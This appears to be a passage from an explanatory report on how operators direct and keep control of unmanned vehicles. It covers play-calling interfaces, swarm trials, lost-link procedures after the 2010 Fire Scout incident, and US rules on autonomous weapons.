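1. **Choose the play.** The operator picks air surveillance from a panel of icons, or clicks a place or vehicle on the map. Clicking the map brings up only the plays that make sense there, so a boat has no ground plays on its menu.
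2. **Fill in the place and vehicles.** The operator marks the location on the map or picks it from a list. The software recommends a vehicle according to travel time, fuel and conditions, and the operator can choose a different one.
3. **Look at the proposed plan.** The route planner finds the quickest way there that avoids no-fly zones, and the map shows it as a dashed line.
4. **Constrain it.** The operator adds what the software may not know, such as poor visibility, which could call for a different camera. They can also set the play's priority.
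5. **Launch it.** The operator clicks a tick mark and the dashed line becomes solid. Every vehicle in the play appears in the same colour.
6. **Change it midway.** The operator opens the running play and edits a detail, for example by changing the drone's circling pattern to a figure of eight.

Cancelling a play releases the whole team at once, but designers must decide beforehand what the vehicles do next. As with a stop order, the right default depends on the vehicle. In the swarm system described below, drones that finished a task flew back to the launch area, while ground robots waited where they were.

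A new play may also leave an old task short of vehicles. The drone sent to look at the boat was patrolling elsewhere, and that area now has less cover. The software could leave the gap, send a replacement, or return the drone to its patrol afterwards. The swarm system could replace a drone with a low battery so that its task continued. A robot disabled by a simulated enemy could resume its earlier task or take a new one once revived. The best time to tell the operator about a gap is when the proposed plan appears, because they can still choose a different vehicle.

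### Testing plays in simulators

The earliest experiments used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues gave each participant up to eight robots to play against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, participants could call plays, steer robots from point to point, or do both.

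In the first experiment, the play interface helped people win more often and finish sooner when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual steering, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how detailed an order could be and whether it could go to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces produced better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight robots.

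That last result matters because play calling relies mainly on its flexibility to cope when circumstances change. Perhaps people with eight robots no longer had time to use the finer controls. The experiment also used a simple game, capture the flag. Two years later, the research company Perceptronics Solutions (2007) noted that few experiments had examined how people supervise unmanned vehicles, particularly with help from automation.

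The IMPACT evaluations used a more realistic job and people with relevant military experience. In the first, six people completed a 20-minute trial with 13 plays and six vehicles. The second had eight people, 25 plays and 12 vehicles (four each for air, land and sea). Each person trained for a full day, then completed four one-hour trials, two with IMPACT and two with a control station that represented the state of the art but had no plays.

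People performed better with IMPACT on several mission measures, needed fewer mouse clicks for their tasks, and found it easier to use. They called 388 plays over 16 hours of trials, or about one every two and a half minutes. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, concluded that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles. It is unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the plays, because IMPACT also recommended vehicles and listed the steps for handling each kind of event. The operators also had less to do because a separate person watched the camera images.

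In the second evaluation, two operators called plays by voice but did not confirm them, so the orders were not sent even though the link was working. They left the window for the unfinished play open and went on to call others. On average, the plays called by voice took more than 14 minutes to complete. When an interface lets operators prepare an order before sending it, they can forget to send it, so the interface should make an unlaunched play hard to overlook.

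TECUMSA (Tasking and Execution of Collaborative Unmanned and Manned Systems with Autonomy) brought play calling to Army aviation. It lets one air mission commander direct several aircraft, some of them crewed. Over two evaluations, 15 Army aviators used it for several hours of simulated air assaults that required them to scout, keep watch and deal with threats in hostile territory. The commander called plays while automation handled the continuous flying.

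Over three years of repeated revisions, the developers came to give what commanders could see as much weight as what they could order. A commander needed to see how the battle was going in relation to their own goals, not just where each aircraft was. This fits the delays that Cummings and Mitchell measured, since a quick way to call a play is of little use to someone who hasn't noticed the need for one. TECUMSA's evaluations are more relevant to the job than a game played by students because they used aviators, but the aviators were still flying in a simulator.

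### Commanding a swarm at Fort Campbell

DARPA tested these methods outdoors in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held six field exercises at military training towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe how their team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, performed in the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The team deployed up to 139 small drones and 44 ground robots, and up to 100 simulated vehicles that the commander directed in the same way. Printed tags around the town represented civilians, enemies and explosives, and some had radio beacons that could disable a passing robot.

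The commander sat in a cinder-block building with no direct view of the swarm and wore a virtual reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town as if on a table, which the commander could turn, enlarge or view from a robot's position. The team called its plays "tactics". Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button.

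As reports came in, the commander redirected the swarm by calling further tactics. The quickest way was to point at a building and order surveillance, and a program called the dispatcher then picked suitable vehicles nearby. The commander could also give a tactic to a labelled group, or choose the tactic and each vehicle individually, which offered more control but took longer. A short menu command could stop a single vehicle or send it home. To end a tactic, the commander selected it from a list of those under way. If a tactic failed, a synthetic voice announced the failure, for example "Surveil failed".

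Orders did not always reach the vehicles because their mobile-phone network needed a clear line of sight to its base station, which the town's buildings sometimes blocked. A bar beside each vehicle showed whether it was connected, and the commander's main display also warned of communication problems. Once the vehicles had a tactic, they planned their own routes, so they did not need constant instructions. But a vehicle out of contact could not receive a change of tactic until it reconnected.

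In a large group, at least one vehicle is nearly always out of contact. If each vehicle has a 95% chance of being connected and failures are independent, an order reaches every vehicle in a group of 20 on the first attempt only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). For 100 vehicles, the figure is below 1%. Real failures tend to cluster, since one building can block several vehicles at once, but the operator still has to expect part of the group to continue the old task. An order that reaches only part of the group can be more dangerous than one that reaches none of it. For example, if only eight of ten drones leave an area, a helicopter crew may be told that the area is clear while two drones are still there. The interface should therefore list the vehicles that have not acknowledged an order, and the dispatcher should keep trying to reach them.

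Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours of work. They also write that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently", which fits the low total if the peaks were short and scattered. Even short peaks matter when several vehicles need new orders at once.

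The measurement probably missed some periods of overload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload using an average from a model of another task. That fixed average couldn't rise when the display became crowded, and the job was largely visual. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and voice data were missing from several. The 3.2% is better read as a rough lower estimate of the share of time spent overloaded.

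Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. The commanders did complete missions, but the conditions limit what that answer means. On the main measurement days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles, and simulated ones took the total past 100. Two commanders shared the shift with the largest swarm, and the team has no workload data from that shift. Both commanders had helped to build the system and used it for several hours a week. One person could decide what the whole swarm did, but other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and looked after the dispatcher.

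### When no preset play fits

The obvious objection to plays is that their designers have to think of them in advance. Hooper, Duffy and colleagues (2015), in *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog*, review earlier warnings that automation becomes brittle in conditions its designers did not expect. They distinguish directability from agility, which they define as a machine's ability to respond effectively to new inputs in a short time. A drone team may obey every preset order and still be of little use if none suits the situation.

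In DARPA's OFFSET scenario at Fort Campbell, for example, vehicles were disabled faster than the team could cope with, often before they had got far into the town. A person with a Bluetooth device walked through the launch area to revive the drones, but for safety had to wait until a large number of them had landed. The commander could not have solved this problem by choosing a better tactic.

Supporters of play calling reply that a play is only a starting point. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, want operators to have all the flexibility a supervisor has with human subordinates. In IMPACT, operators could edit a play, build one from its parts or steer a vehicle by hand. The second RoboFlag experiment and IHMC's 2013 experience with editable scripts support this view.

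Finer control of one vehicle takes time away from the others. Suppose an operator has 12 drones, each of which needs 20 seconds of attention after every 240 seconds alone. The original formula gives a fan-out of 13, one more than the operator has. The 12 drones take up 240 seconds of every 260-second cycle, which leaves 20 seconds to spare. If the operator steers one drone by hand for two minutes, the others lose 100 seconds of attention between them, enough to make five drones miss their turn.

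So the reply holds when only a few vehicles need unusual handling and the rest can safely wait. It is weakest when something unexpected affects the whole group. Designers can help by including a few plays that suit almost any emergency, such as "hold outside this boundary" or "everyone return", and by keeping some of the operator's time free, since an operator working at full fan-out has no time to improvise.

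### Giving orders in ordinary language

Speech could make unusual orders quicker, since an operator can say things that no designer put on a menu, but this was hard with the older technology in IMPACT. In the first evaluation, its speech system could recognize 84 words and 2,160 phrases, and it got about 22% of words wrong even when people used the approved phrasing. After the developers expanded the vocabulary to 322 words and tens of millions of phrases, the error rate was about 23% on approved phrasing and 34% across everything people said.

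At a 23% error rate, a five-word order such as "air surveillance at Point Alpha" would come through intact only about a quarter of the time, if the errors were independent. This may help explain why operators called just three of the 388 plays by voice. Yet they often used speech to ask questions, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. Mishearing a question is less serious because the operator can usually just ask again, while a misheard order can send a vehicle to the wrong place.

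Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can interpret requests in many wordings, so operators no longer need to memorise approved phrases. The errors that remain are harder to spot. If an operator says "keep everyone south of the river until the helicopter's gone", the model has to work out who "everyone" includes and what counts as gone. It could get every word right and still choose the wrong boundary. Barnes and colleagues warned in 2017 that a machine may misinterpret the purpose of a command if its picture of the situation differs from the operator's.

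Counting wrong words is a poor way to judge such a system, because missing the word "not" can reverse an order but counts as one error, the same as missing "please". A more useful test would record how often the system picks the wrong play, place or vehicles, how often it omits a limit from the order, and how many of these mistakes the operator catches before launch.

Plays are a practical way to catch them. The model can turn a spoken request into a play with the details filled in, and the operator can check the dashed routes on the map before launching it. That check takes a few seconds, which the operator may not have if a helicopter is close. Designers could let a short list of orders, such as holding position or returning to base, take effect immediately, provided those actions are safe wherever the vehicles are.

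## When the link to a drone fails: the Fire Scout flight of 2010 and lost-link procedures

The commanders at Fort Campbell could not give a new tactic to a vehicle that had dropped off the network. Engineers call it a "lost link" when a machine and its operator can no longer exchange messages. An aircraft cannot simply stop and wait for the link to return, so someone must program it beforehand with a lost-link procedure, instructions to follow when the link fails. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link in Maryland, failed to follow its procedure and flew towards Washington.

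### The flight of 2 August 2010

The MQ-8B Fire Scout was an unmanned helicopter, nearly 24 feet long, that Northrop Grumman based on a small crewed model. The Navy was testing six for surveillance. The aircraft in the 2010 flight was due to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, part of the Patuxent River naval air station, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that ground operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff.

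A Navy officer said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that the helicopter should then have returned to the airfield at once and landed. Instead it flew about 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington. FlightGlobal reported that it veered away from the base, but The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* describes it as continuing on its course.

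The operators regained control after about 20 minutes by switching to another ground control station, and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. The helicopter's radio was evidently working by then, since the other station could reach it. A spare station is therefore worth having even if the first one rarely fails.

The flight disturbed very little traffic, and no other aircraft had to change course. The helicopter's transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, signalled the loss of communications, and the Navy kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) informed. CBS News noted that aircraft had strayed into Washington's restricted airspace about twice a day since 2001.

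Military commanders took the incident more seriously. Admiral Winnefeld, the head of the North American air defence command, later said the helicopter was heading for the heart of the capital region. Space Daily reported that the command was about to scramble F-16 fighters when the operators regained control. Winnefeld described a choice between letting the helicopter run out of fuel, preferably over a farmer's field, and shooting it down. The helicopter had flown 23 miles in about 20 minutes and was still about 40 miles from the city. At that speed, roughly 70 miles an hour, it would have arrived in about 35 minutes.

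The Navy suspended Fire Scout flights during its investigation, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Scout Grounded After Lost Comms Incident*. It also restricted how operators could use the aircraft and changed the software. It expected to resume flying in early September.

### A command at the wrong moment

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. The Register, drawing on Aviation Week's reporting, wrote that a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the software abandoned it. The Register did not blame the operators.

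The Navy's statement did not explain the flaw itself, but this sequence would fit the reports:

1. Messages stop arriving, and a timer on the aircraft runs out.
2. The software begins to switch from the mission route to the return route.
3. One more command gets through. The software treats it as a sign that the link is back, and cancels the switch.
4. The link is still down, but nothing restarts the timer. The aircraft flies on with neither an operator nor a procedure.

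A fault like this is hard to find by flying. Suppose the software is vulnerable for a fifth of a second each time the link is lost, and operators send one command a minute. A command would then arrive during that time in about one of every 300 lost links (0.2 ÷ 60). The Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but that is weak evidence about an event that rare. The real chance may be higher, because operators who suspect a problem tend to send more commands.

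Engineers can guard against it by making the aircraft finish its procedure unless contact has been steady for some time, and by restarting the timer after every message. They can also test the changeover in a simulator by sending commands at every stage.

The Register also describes a similar failure in another military drone, an MQ-9 Reaper that did not follow its lost-link procedure over Afghanistan. Its operators could not regain control, and a crewed US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

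### How a lost-link procedure works

A drone's link consists of an uplink, which carries orders to the drone, and a downlink, which carries its reports back. Losing either one counts as lost link. If only the uplink fails, the operator may still see the drone's position but cannot change it. If only the downlink fails, the drone may still receive orders, but the operator cannot confirm that it has carried them out.

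When no commands arrive, a drone cannot determine whether the link has failed or the operator has sent none. Ground stations therefore usually send short routine messages, and the drone measures the time since the last one arrived. In the FAA's *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019), an advisory committee recommended standard procedures based on such a timer.

Links often drop briefly because of weather or a sharp turn. The committee used definitions from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, which distinguish a brief interruption from a lost link. An interruption becomes a lost link when it exceeds the "decision time", the longest the pilot or aircraft may wait before declaring the link lost.

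A short decision time makes the drone abandon its work whenever a hill blocks the link, and a long one leaves it flying on old orders. At 40 metres per second, the survey drone covers 400 metres before a 10-second timer runs out and 2.4 kilometres before a 60-second timer does. The longer distance would take it into the helicopter's airspace if that begins 2 kilometres ahead. The committee expected the decision time to be much longer in high-altitude cruise than near an airport.

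When a large drone loses its link, it changes its transponder code to 7400 to alert air traffic controllers. Without this code, they may learn of the problem only when the pilot telephones or the aircraft turns unexpectedly.

**Acting.** Designers and operators choose among several responses, often in combination.

| Response | Why choose it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle at a set point | Gives the link time to recover and controllers time to clear a path | Fuel runs down, and several drones may need the same point |
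| Climb | Can restore a radio path that a hill was blocking | The drone may enter another aircraft's altitude |
| Return: fly a stored route to base | Brings the drone back within direct radio range | The route may be out of date |
| Land at a chosen site | Gets the drone out of the air sooner | It descends through other traffic, and the site may be occupied |
| Continue the planned flight | Changes least for everyone nearby | The operator may have wanted to change that plan |
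| End the flight deliberately | Limits where the drone can come down | It destroys the drone and may endanger people below |

Ending the flight is a last resort. One definition of lost-link procedures, reproduced in a National Academies report, requires it if the link cannot be restored. An armed drone also needs limits on what it may attack while out of contact.

The US Defense Department tested combinations of these responses with the FAA between 2012 and 2015. On arrival at an airport, a drone that had lost its link flew to a holding point kept clear of other traffic. Drones that could land automatically waited for a set time, then landed. The others circled until someone fixed the problem. The holding points worked well, but the tests involved few aircraft, and later studies suggested there could be problems if several drones needed to hold near one airport.

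The plan a drone stores for a lost link needs updating during the flight, because a response that is sensible just after takeoff may be a bad one an hour later. Under the Defense Department's procedures, the pilot changed the plan at marked points on the route, first when leaving the departure area and again when entering the arrival area. If the pilot forgot the first change, the drone would still have instructions in mid-journey to return to a point near the runway.

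When the link returns, the operator first has to learn where the drone is, how much fuel it has and which part of the lost-link procedure it is following. Until then, it is safer for the drone to continue the procedure, because the link may drop again and air traffic controllers may have moved other aircraft out of its way. MAVLink automatically resends commands, which helps on a poor link, but a command sent before the loss could arrive after the situation has changed. Designers can give each command an expiry time and require the operator to confirm the next move before the drone leaves its lost-link route.

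### When the way home is out of date

Suppose the survey drone takes off from the van with an instruction to fly straight home if the link fails for 30 seconds. The valley is clear, so this is a good plan. Later the authorities reserve a circle of airspace around the rescue helicopter, with a 1-kilometre radius. The operator then orders the drone to survey the far bank, well outside the circle, and the drone accepts the order.

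The drone is 6 kilometres from the van, and the helicopter is halfway between them. Then a ridge blocks the link. After 30 seconds the drone turns for home along the stored line. The edge of the circle of reserved airspace is 2 kilometres away, so the drone reaches it in another 50 seconds (2,000 m ÷ 40 m/s) and then takes 50 seconds to cross the circle. The operator can see all this coming on a map but can do nothing except call the helicopter crew.

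Every part of the system has worked as designed. The operator redirected the mission but left the lost-link procedure alone.

A safer route would pass through a point 4 kilometres south of the helicopter. Each of its two legs is the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4 kilometres, so each leg is 5 kilometres and the whole route is 10. The drone would stay at least 2.4 kilometres from the helicopter. But the trip home would take 250 seconds instead of 150, so the drone would have to reserve enough extra battery for 100 more seconds of flight and might have to end the survey sooner.

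The new return route is also an order, so it has to meet the same time condition as any other, but nobody knows when the link will fail. The safest sequence is to send the new return route first, wait for the drone to confirm it, and only then send the drone across the valley. An interface could draw the lost-link return route beside the mission route and warn the operator when a newly closed area overlaps the return route.

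### What air traffic controllers need

When a drone loses its link, its pilot can no longer turn it at an air traffic controller's request, so the controller has to move other aircraft instead. To do that, the controller needs to know where the drone will go. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, describes a simulation for NASA that tested how much different lost-link procedures disrupted controllers' work.

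Twelve retired controllers with an average of 25 years' experience took part in the simulation, which reproduced the busy airspace on the approach to Los Angeles, where they had all worked. Each handled ten runs of 17 minutes with normal traffic and one drone modelled on the Predator. In some runs the drone lost its link, then either turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or continued on its planned route. In others it kept its link and either made an emergency landing because of falling oil pressure or had no problem.

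The procedures made no statistically significant difference to safety, efficiency or workload. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed an average of 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after a minute, and 0.46 times when it made an emergency landing. Each procedure was tested in 24 runs, so the totals were about 20 and 11. That difference could matter in real traffic, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance.

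The controllers did have a clear preference for the drone to continue on its planned route, which they ranked best for safety, efficiency and workload. They ranked turning back after eight minutes second, turning back after one minute third, and the emergency landing last. They favoured procedures in which the drone manoeuvred less and later.

Even the favourite procedure contained an outdated instruction. The drone's pilot had asked to change altitude earlier in the run, but when the link failed, the drone went back to the altitude in its original plan, a change of 1,000 feet. Fern and colleagues cite reports of real drones that left their assigned altitude or changed heading unexpectedly after losing their link.

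The absence of measured harm is weak evidence that lost links are harmless. These controllers were unusually skilled and used to slow, special flights such as police helicopters. Fern and colleagues also point out that their experiment included no runs without a drone, and that designers had chosen the procedures to cause little disruption. The simulated drone always followed its program, and its pilot could still talk to the controller. The Fire Scout did not follow its program, so a controller who had cleared a path back to Webster Field would have cleared the wrong airspace.

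A later FAA simulation measured how much warning controllers want. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, put ten working controllers in charge of high-altitude traffic over the western United States. After a drone began to transmit code 7400, the controllers waited one or four minutes to learn its lost-link route. The drone turned onto that route two or four minutes later. The information came on paper, by voice from the drone's pilot, or automatically on the controller's screen.

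The controllers could cope with waiting four minutes to learn the drone's new route but preferred to wait one. They then wanted at least four more minutes before the drone turned. With only two, many did not finish entering the route into their computers in time. They rated overall safety at 9.4 out of 10 when the route appeared automatically, 8.7 when it came on paper and 7.7 when the pilot read it out. These ratings are opinions. Only three pairs of aircraft came too close in the study, and none involved the drone that had lost its link.

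Thompson and colleagues recommend giving controllers the route within two minutes and allowing no turn for at least four minutes after that. If controllers receive the route only after the full two minutes, the drone must fly straight for at least six minutes. The slower of the two simulated drones cruised at 214 knots and would cover about 21 nautical miles in six minutes. That suits an aircraft high above the mountains, but the survey drone would travel more than 14 kilometres in the same time and leave the valley. A small drone near the ground therefore needs a much shorter wait.

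They also had to choose whether the drone would turn at a fixed place on its route or at a set time after the code appeared. They chose the fixed place because a controller can enter it at once and warn colleagues in the next sector, whereas the position of a timed turn depends on how far the drone has flown. They did not run the timed version for comparison, so the case for a fixed place rests on their reasoning.

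A drone that replanned in the air might find a shorter or safer way home, but it would be less predictable, because controllers could not prepare for a route it had yet to work out.

### The rules now

When Fern and colleagues ran their study, the United States had no standard lost-link procedure for large drones. Operators agreed on a procedure with the FAA for each aircraft and mission. In 2019 the advisory committee was still asking for standard procedures for each phase of flight. It also wanted flight plans to list a telephone number for the drone's ground station, so that controllers could call the pilot if the radio relay through the aircraft failed along with the link.

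Small commercial drones fall under separate rules, Part 107, which require the pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Beyond Line of Sight* that this is a serious limit after disasters, when inspections may need to cover dozens of miles. Longer flights would be more useful there, but hills and damaged phone networks make it harder to keep a link.

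On 7 August 2025, the FAA published Part 108, a proposal for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. It would cover flights at or below 400 feet, from approved sites and within approved areas. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators would have to assess hazards before each flight and ensure good communications coverage, with particular attention to lost links. The altitude limit would exclude a flight like the Fire Scout's.

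Its most disputed part would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to these drones in some circumstances, though not near airports and heliports or over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. A lost link strengthens AOPA's argument because the operator can no longer steer the drone. If the drone also cannot detect a nearby aircraft, only that aircraft's pilot can avoid a collision, and the pilot may not have seen the drone.

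The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026 with a notice headed *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. It was then about to miss a 1 February deadline that President Trump had set by executive order (DroneXL, 2026). On 10 July the agency sent a final text to the White House office that reviews regulations, but did not make the contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

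The FAA also missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026. The rule was still under review the next morning, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Part 107 and its waivers therefore still apply, and the final lost-link requirements may differ from those proposed.

### Orders that nobody meant to send

Lost-link procedures deal with orders that fail to arrive, but a US Navy accident in June 2025 involved an order that an unmanned vessel should never have received. A support boat was towing the vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

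A preliminary investigation found that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" to start its engine, according to a Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command. The Navy halted the experiment for a safety review and added new procedures.

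Jeans reported for Reuters in August 2025 that a second accident happened a few weeks after the first. One drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials tried to fix the software, another struck its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The source's account does not show that a mistaken order caused the collision, so only the towing accident is a clear example of that.

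The Pentagon's innovation unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Neither the unit nor the company explained why.

The vessel in the towing accident received the order, so a better radio would not have prevented the accident. The vessel needed a check that would reject the order. Software can reject an engine start while a boat is under tow, just as it can stop a stray command from cancelling a lost-link procedure, but only if it correctly identifies the machine's current state. A physical switch that disconnects the engine before towing begins would work even if the software got that state wrong.

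## Weapons and combat drones that may lose contact

A survey drone that loses its link can usually circle or fly home, but an armed drone may be on its way to attack when it loses contact. Its designers and commanders must decide beforehand whether it should continue if nobody can call it off. Cruise missiles raised a simpler form of this problem before combat drones did.

### A missile that can take a new target

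The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile, in effect a small jet aircraft that flies low to its target and explodes there. Older versions flew to a target that planners had programmed before launch. The Block IV version, which entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. A controller can use the link to switch the missile to one of 15 alternate targets stored on board, send it the coordinates of a new target, or make it circle and wait. The missile can also send back a picture from its camera.

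A stored alternate target is much quicker to use than a new one. Planners have already worked out the route and checked what stands nearby, so the order only has to name the alternate. Someone must find a new target, check for civilians, get approval and plan a path around hills and defences before sending the order.

The missile cruises at about 880 kilometres an hour, or 244 metres per second, and can fly about 1,600 kilometres. A flight of that length takes nearly 110 minutes, and the controller can redirect the missile during most of it. At 30 kilometres from the target, about two minutes remain (30,000 ÷ 244 = 123 seconds). That may be enough time to choose a stored alternate target, but probably not to get a new one approved.

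Fuel also limits the choice. After flying 1,300 kilometres, the missile has enough fuel for another 300. Circling for ten minutes uses 147 of those, so a controller who waits that long for a better target roughly halves the missile's remaining range.

A Tomahawk missile cannot land, so operators call off an attack by sending it somewhere it can crash harmlessly. If the link fails, it flies on to the last target it accepted, as older versions did. A person chose that target, but nobody can redirect the missile if they then learn that a hospital has moved into the building.

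### The US rules on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department first set rules for autonomy in weapons in 2012, in Directive 3000.09, and rewrote them in January 2023. The newer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. The last column below follows from those definitions.

| Class | Who selects the target | What a lost link takes away |
|---|---|---|
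| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon may then home in by itself | The chance to cancel the attack or change the target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and end the attack | The supervision |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Any chance to stop it that the operator still had |

A Tomahawk belongs in the first row. A supervised weapon is classed separately because its operator can intervene. If it loses its link and keeps attacking, it behaves like the weapons in the bottom row.

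Designers of all three classes must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has never clearly defined the phrase. The vagueness is deliberate. US diplomats argued in a 2016 statement, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the right level of judgement changes with the setting. People can exercise this judgement entirely before launch, so the standard does not require a working communications link.

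The 2023 text's limits on time and place are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. When the link is down, it can't get that input, so it must end the attack. This is the closest the text comes to a lost-link procedure.

A limit on time or area works only if the weapon can detect that it has passed the limit. A time limit is fairly dependable because a clock needs no radio. An area limit is less dependable because an enemy who jams the command link may also be jamming satellite navigation. A drone that has drifted two kilometres off course could then attack outside its permitted area while its software still places it inside.

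The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These rules cover expressing the order and confirming the result, two of the seven steps in a redirection, but they can't ensure that the order arrives.

The 2012 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no such clause. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks.

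The change probably matters less than it appears to. A weapon that chose new targets after losing contact would no longer meet the definition of semi-autonomous, and would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts some weapons from that review, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to limit such waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

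A further revision is under way or already complete. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The updated text may differ from the 2023 rules described here.

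The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that kept its own remote off switch, even as a safety measure, would violate this requirement.

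Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to the department, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that adversaries might trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons so that allies would withdraw access to their bases or airspace.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on 10 June that would put more detailed duties into law. The Arms Control Association reports that weapons would need a method for intervention or termination, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and enough monitoring data for their controllers. The department would also have to record failures and near misses. This record may prove the most useful requirement for weapons that lose contact, because it would show how often the manual fail-safe is useless because the controller can't reach the weapon.

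### Goals and limits agreed before the link fails

The Defense Science Board named poor directability as a barrier to trust and listed intermittent communications among six operational challenges that autonomy can help with. The military therefore wants machines that follow orders sent during a mission but can keep operating sensibly if they lose contact.

DARPA's programme Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) developed software that let a group of existing drones work under a single commander with very little radio traffic. The commander sets goals and limits in advance. In flight, the drones exchange brief updates instead of continuous video, divide the work between them, and report to the commander when they can. If they lose contact, they keep working towards the goals the commander set.

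DARPA tested the software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018 and 2019. In the later series, one commander gave objectives to as many as six real drones and 24 simulated ones, which stood in for strike aircraft. The drones had to find and engage targets behind simulated air defences while testers cut off their communications and satellite navigation for long periods. DARPA reported that the drones dealt with both planned targets and targets that appeared without warning.

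So a group of drones can keep going without orders. It is harder to judge from these tests whether the group does what its commander would have wanted, because DARPA did not report in its announcement how often the drones picked something that a person would have rejected. The test range also had no ambulances or refugees, which make such choices hard.

Brief updates still allow some redirection, but with a delay. If a group of drones can contact its commander only once every ten minutes, an order to call off an attack takes five minutes on average to reach it, and ten at worst. Designers can limit the harm from this delay by making each permission to attack expire after a set time unless the commander renews it.

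A longer expiry time leads to fewer abandoned attacks but lets the drones act on older decisions. Suppose contact is attempted every ten minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. If permission lasts 15 minutes, a single miss ends it, so the drones abandon the attack at one contact in ten. If it lasts 25 minutes, they abandon the attack only after two misses in a row, or about once in 100 (0.1 × 0.1), but they may act on a decision that is 25 minutes old. Jamming makes misses cluster, so two in a row would be more likely than this estimate. The enemy also has an incentive to jam, because blocking the signal for long enough sends the whole group home.

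Just Security describes how quickly a targeting decision can become outdated. A brigade sends a swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a "specific target group" under the directive, so a person has selected the target. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them individually.

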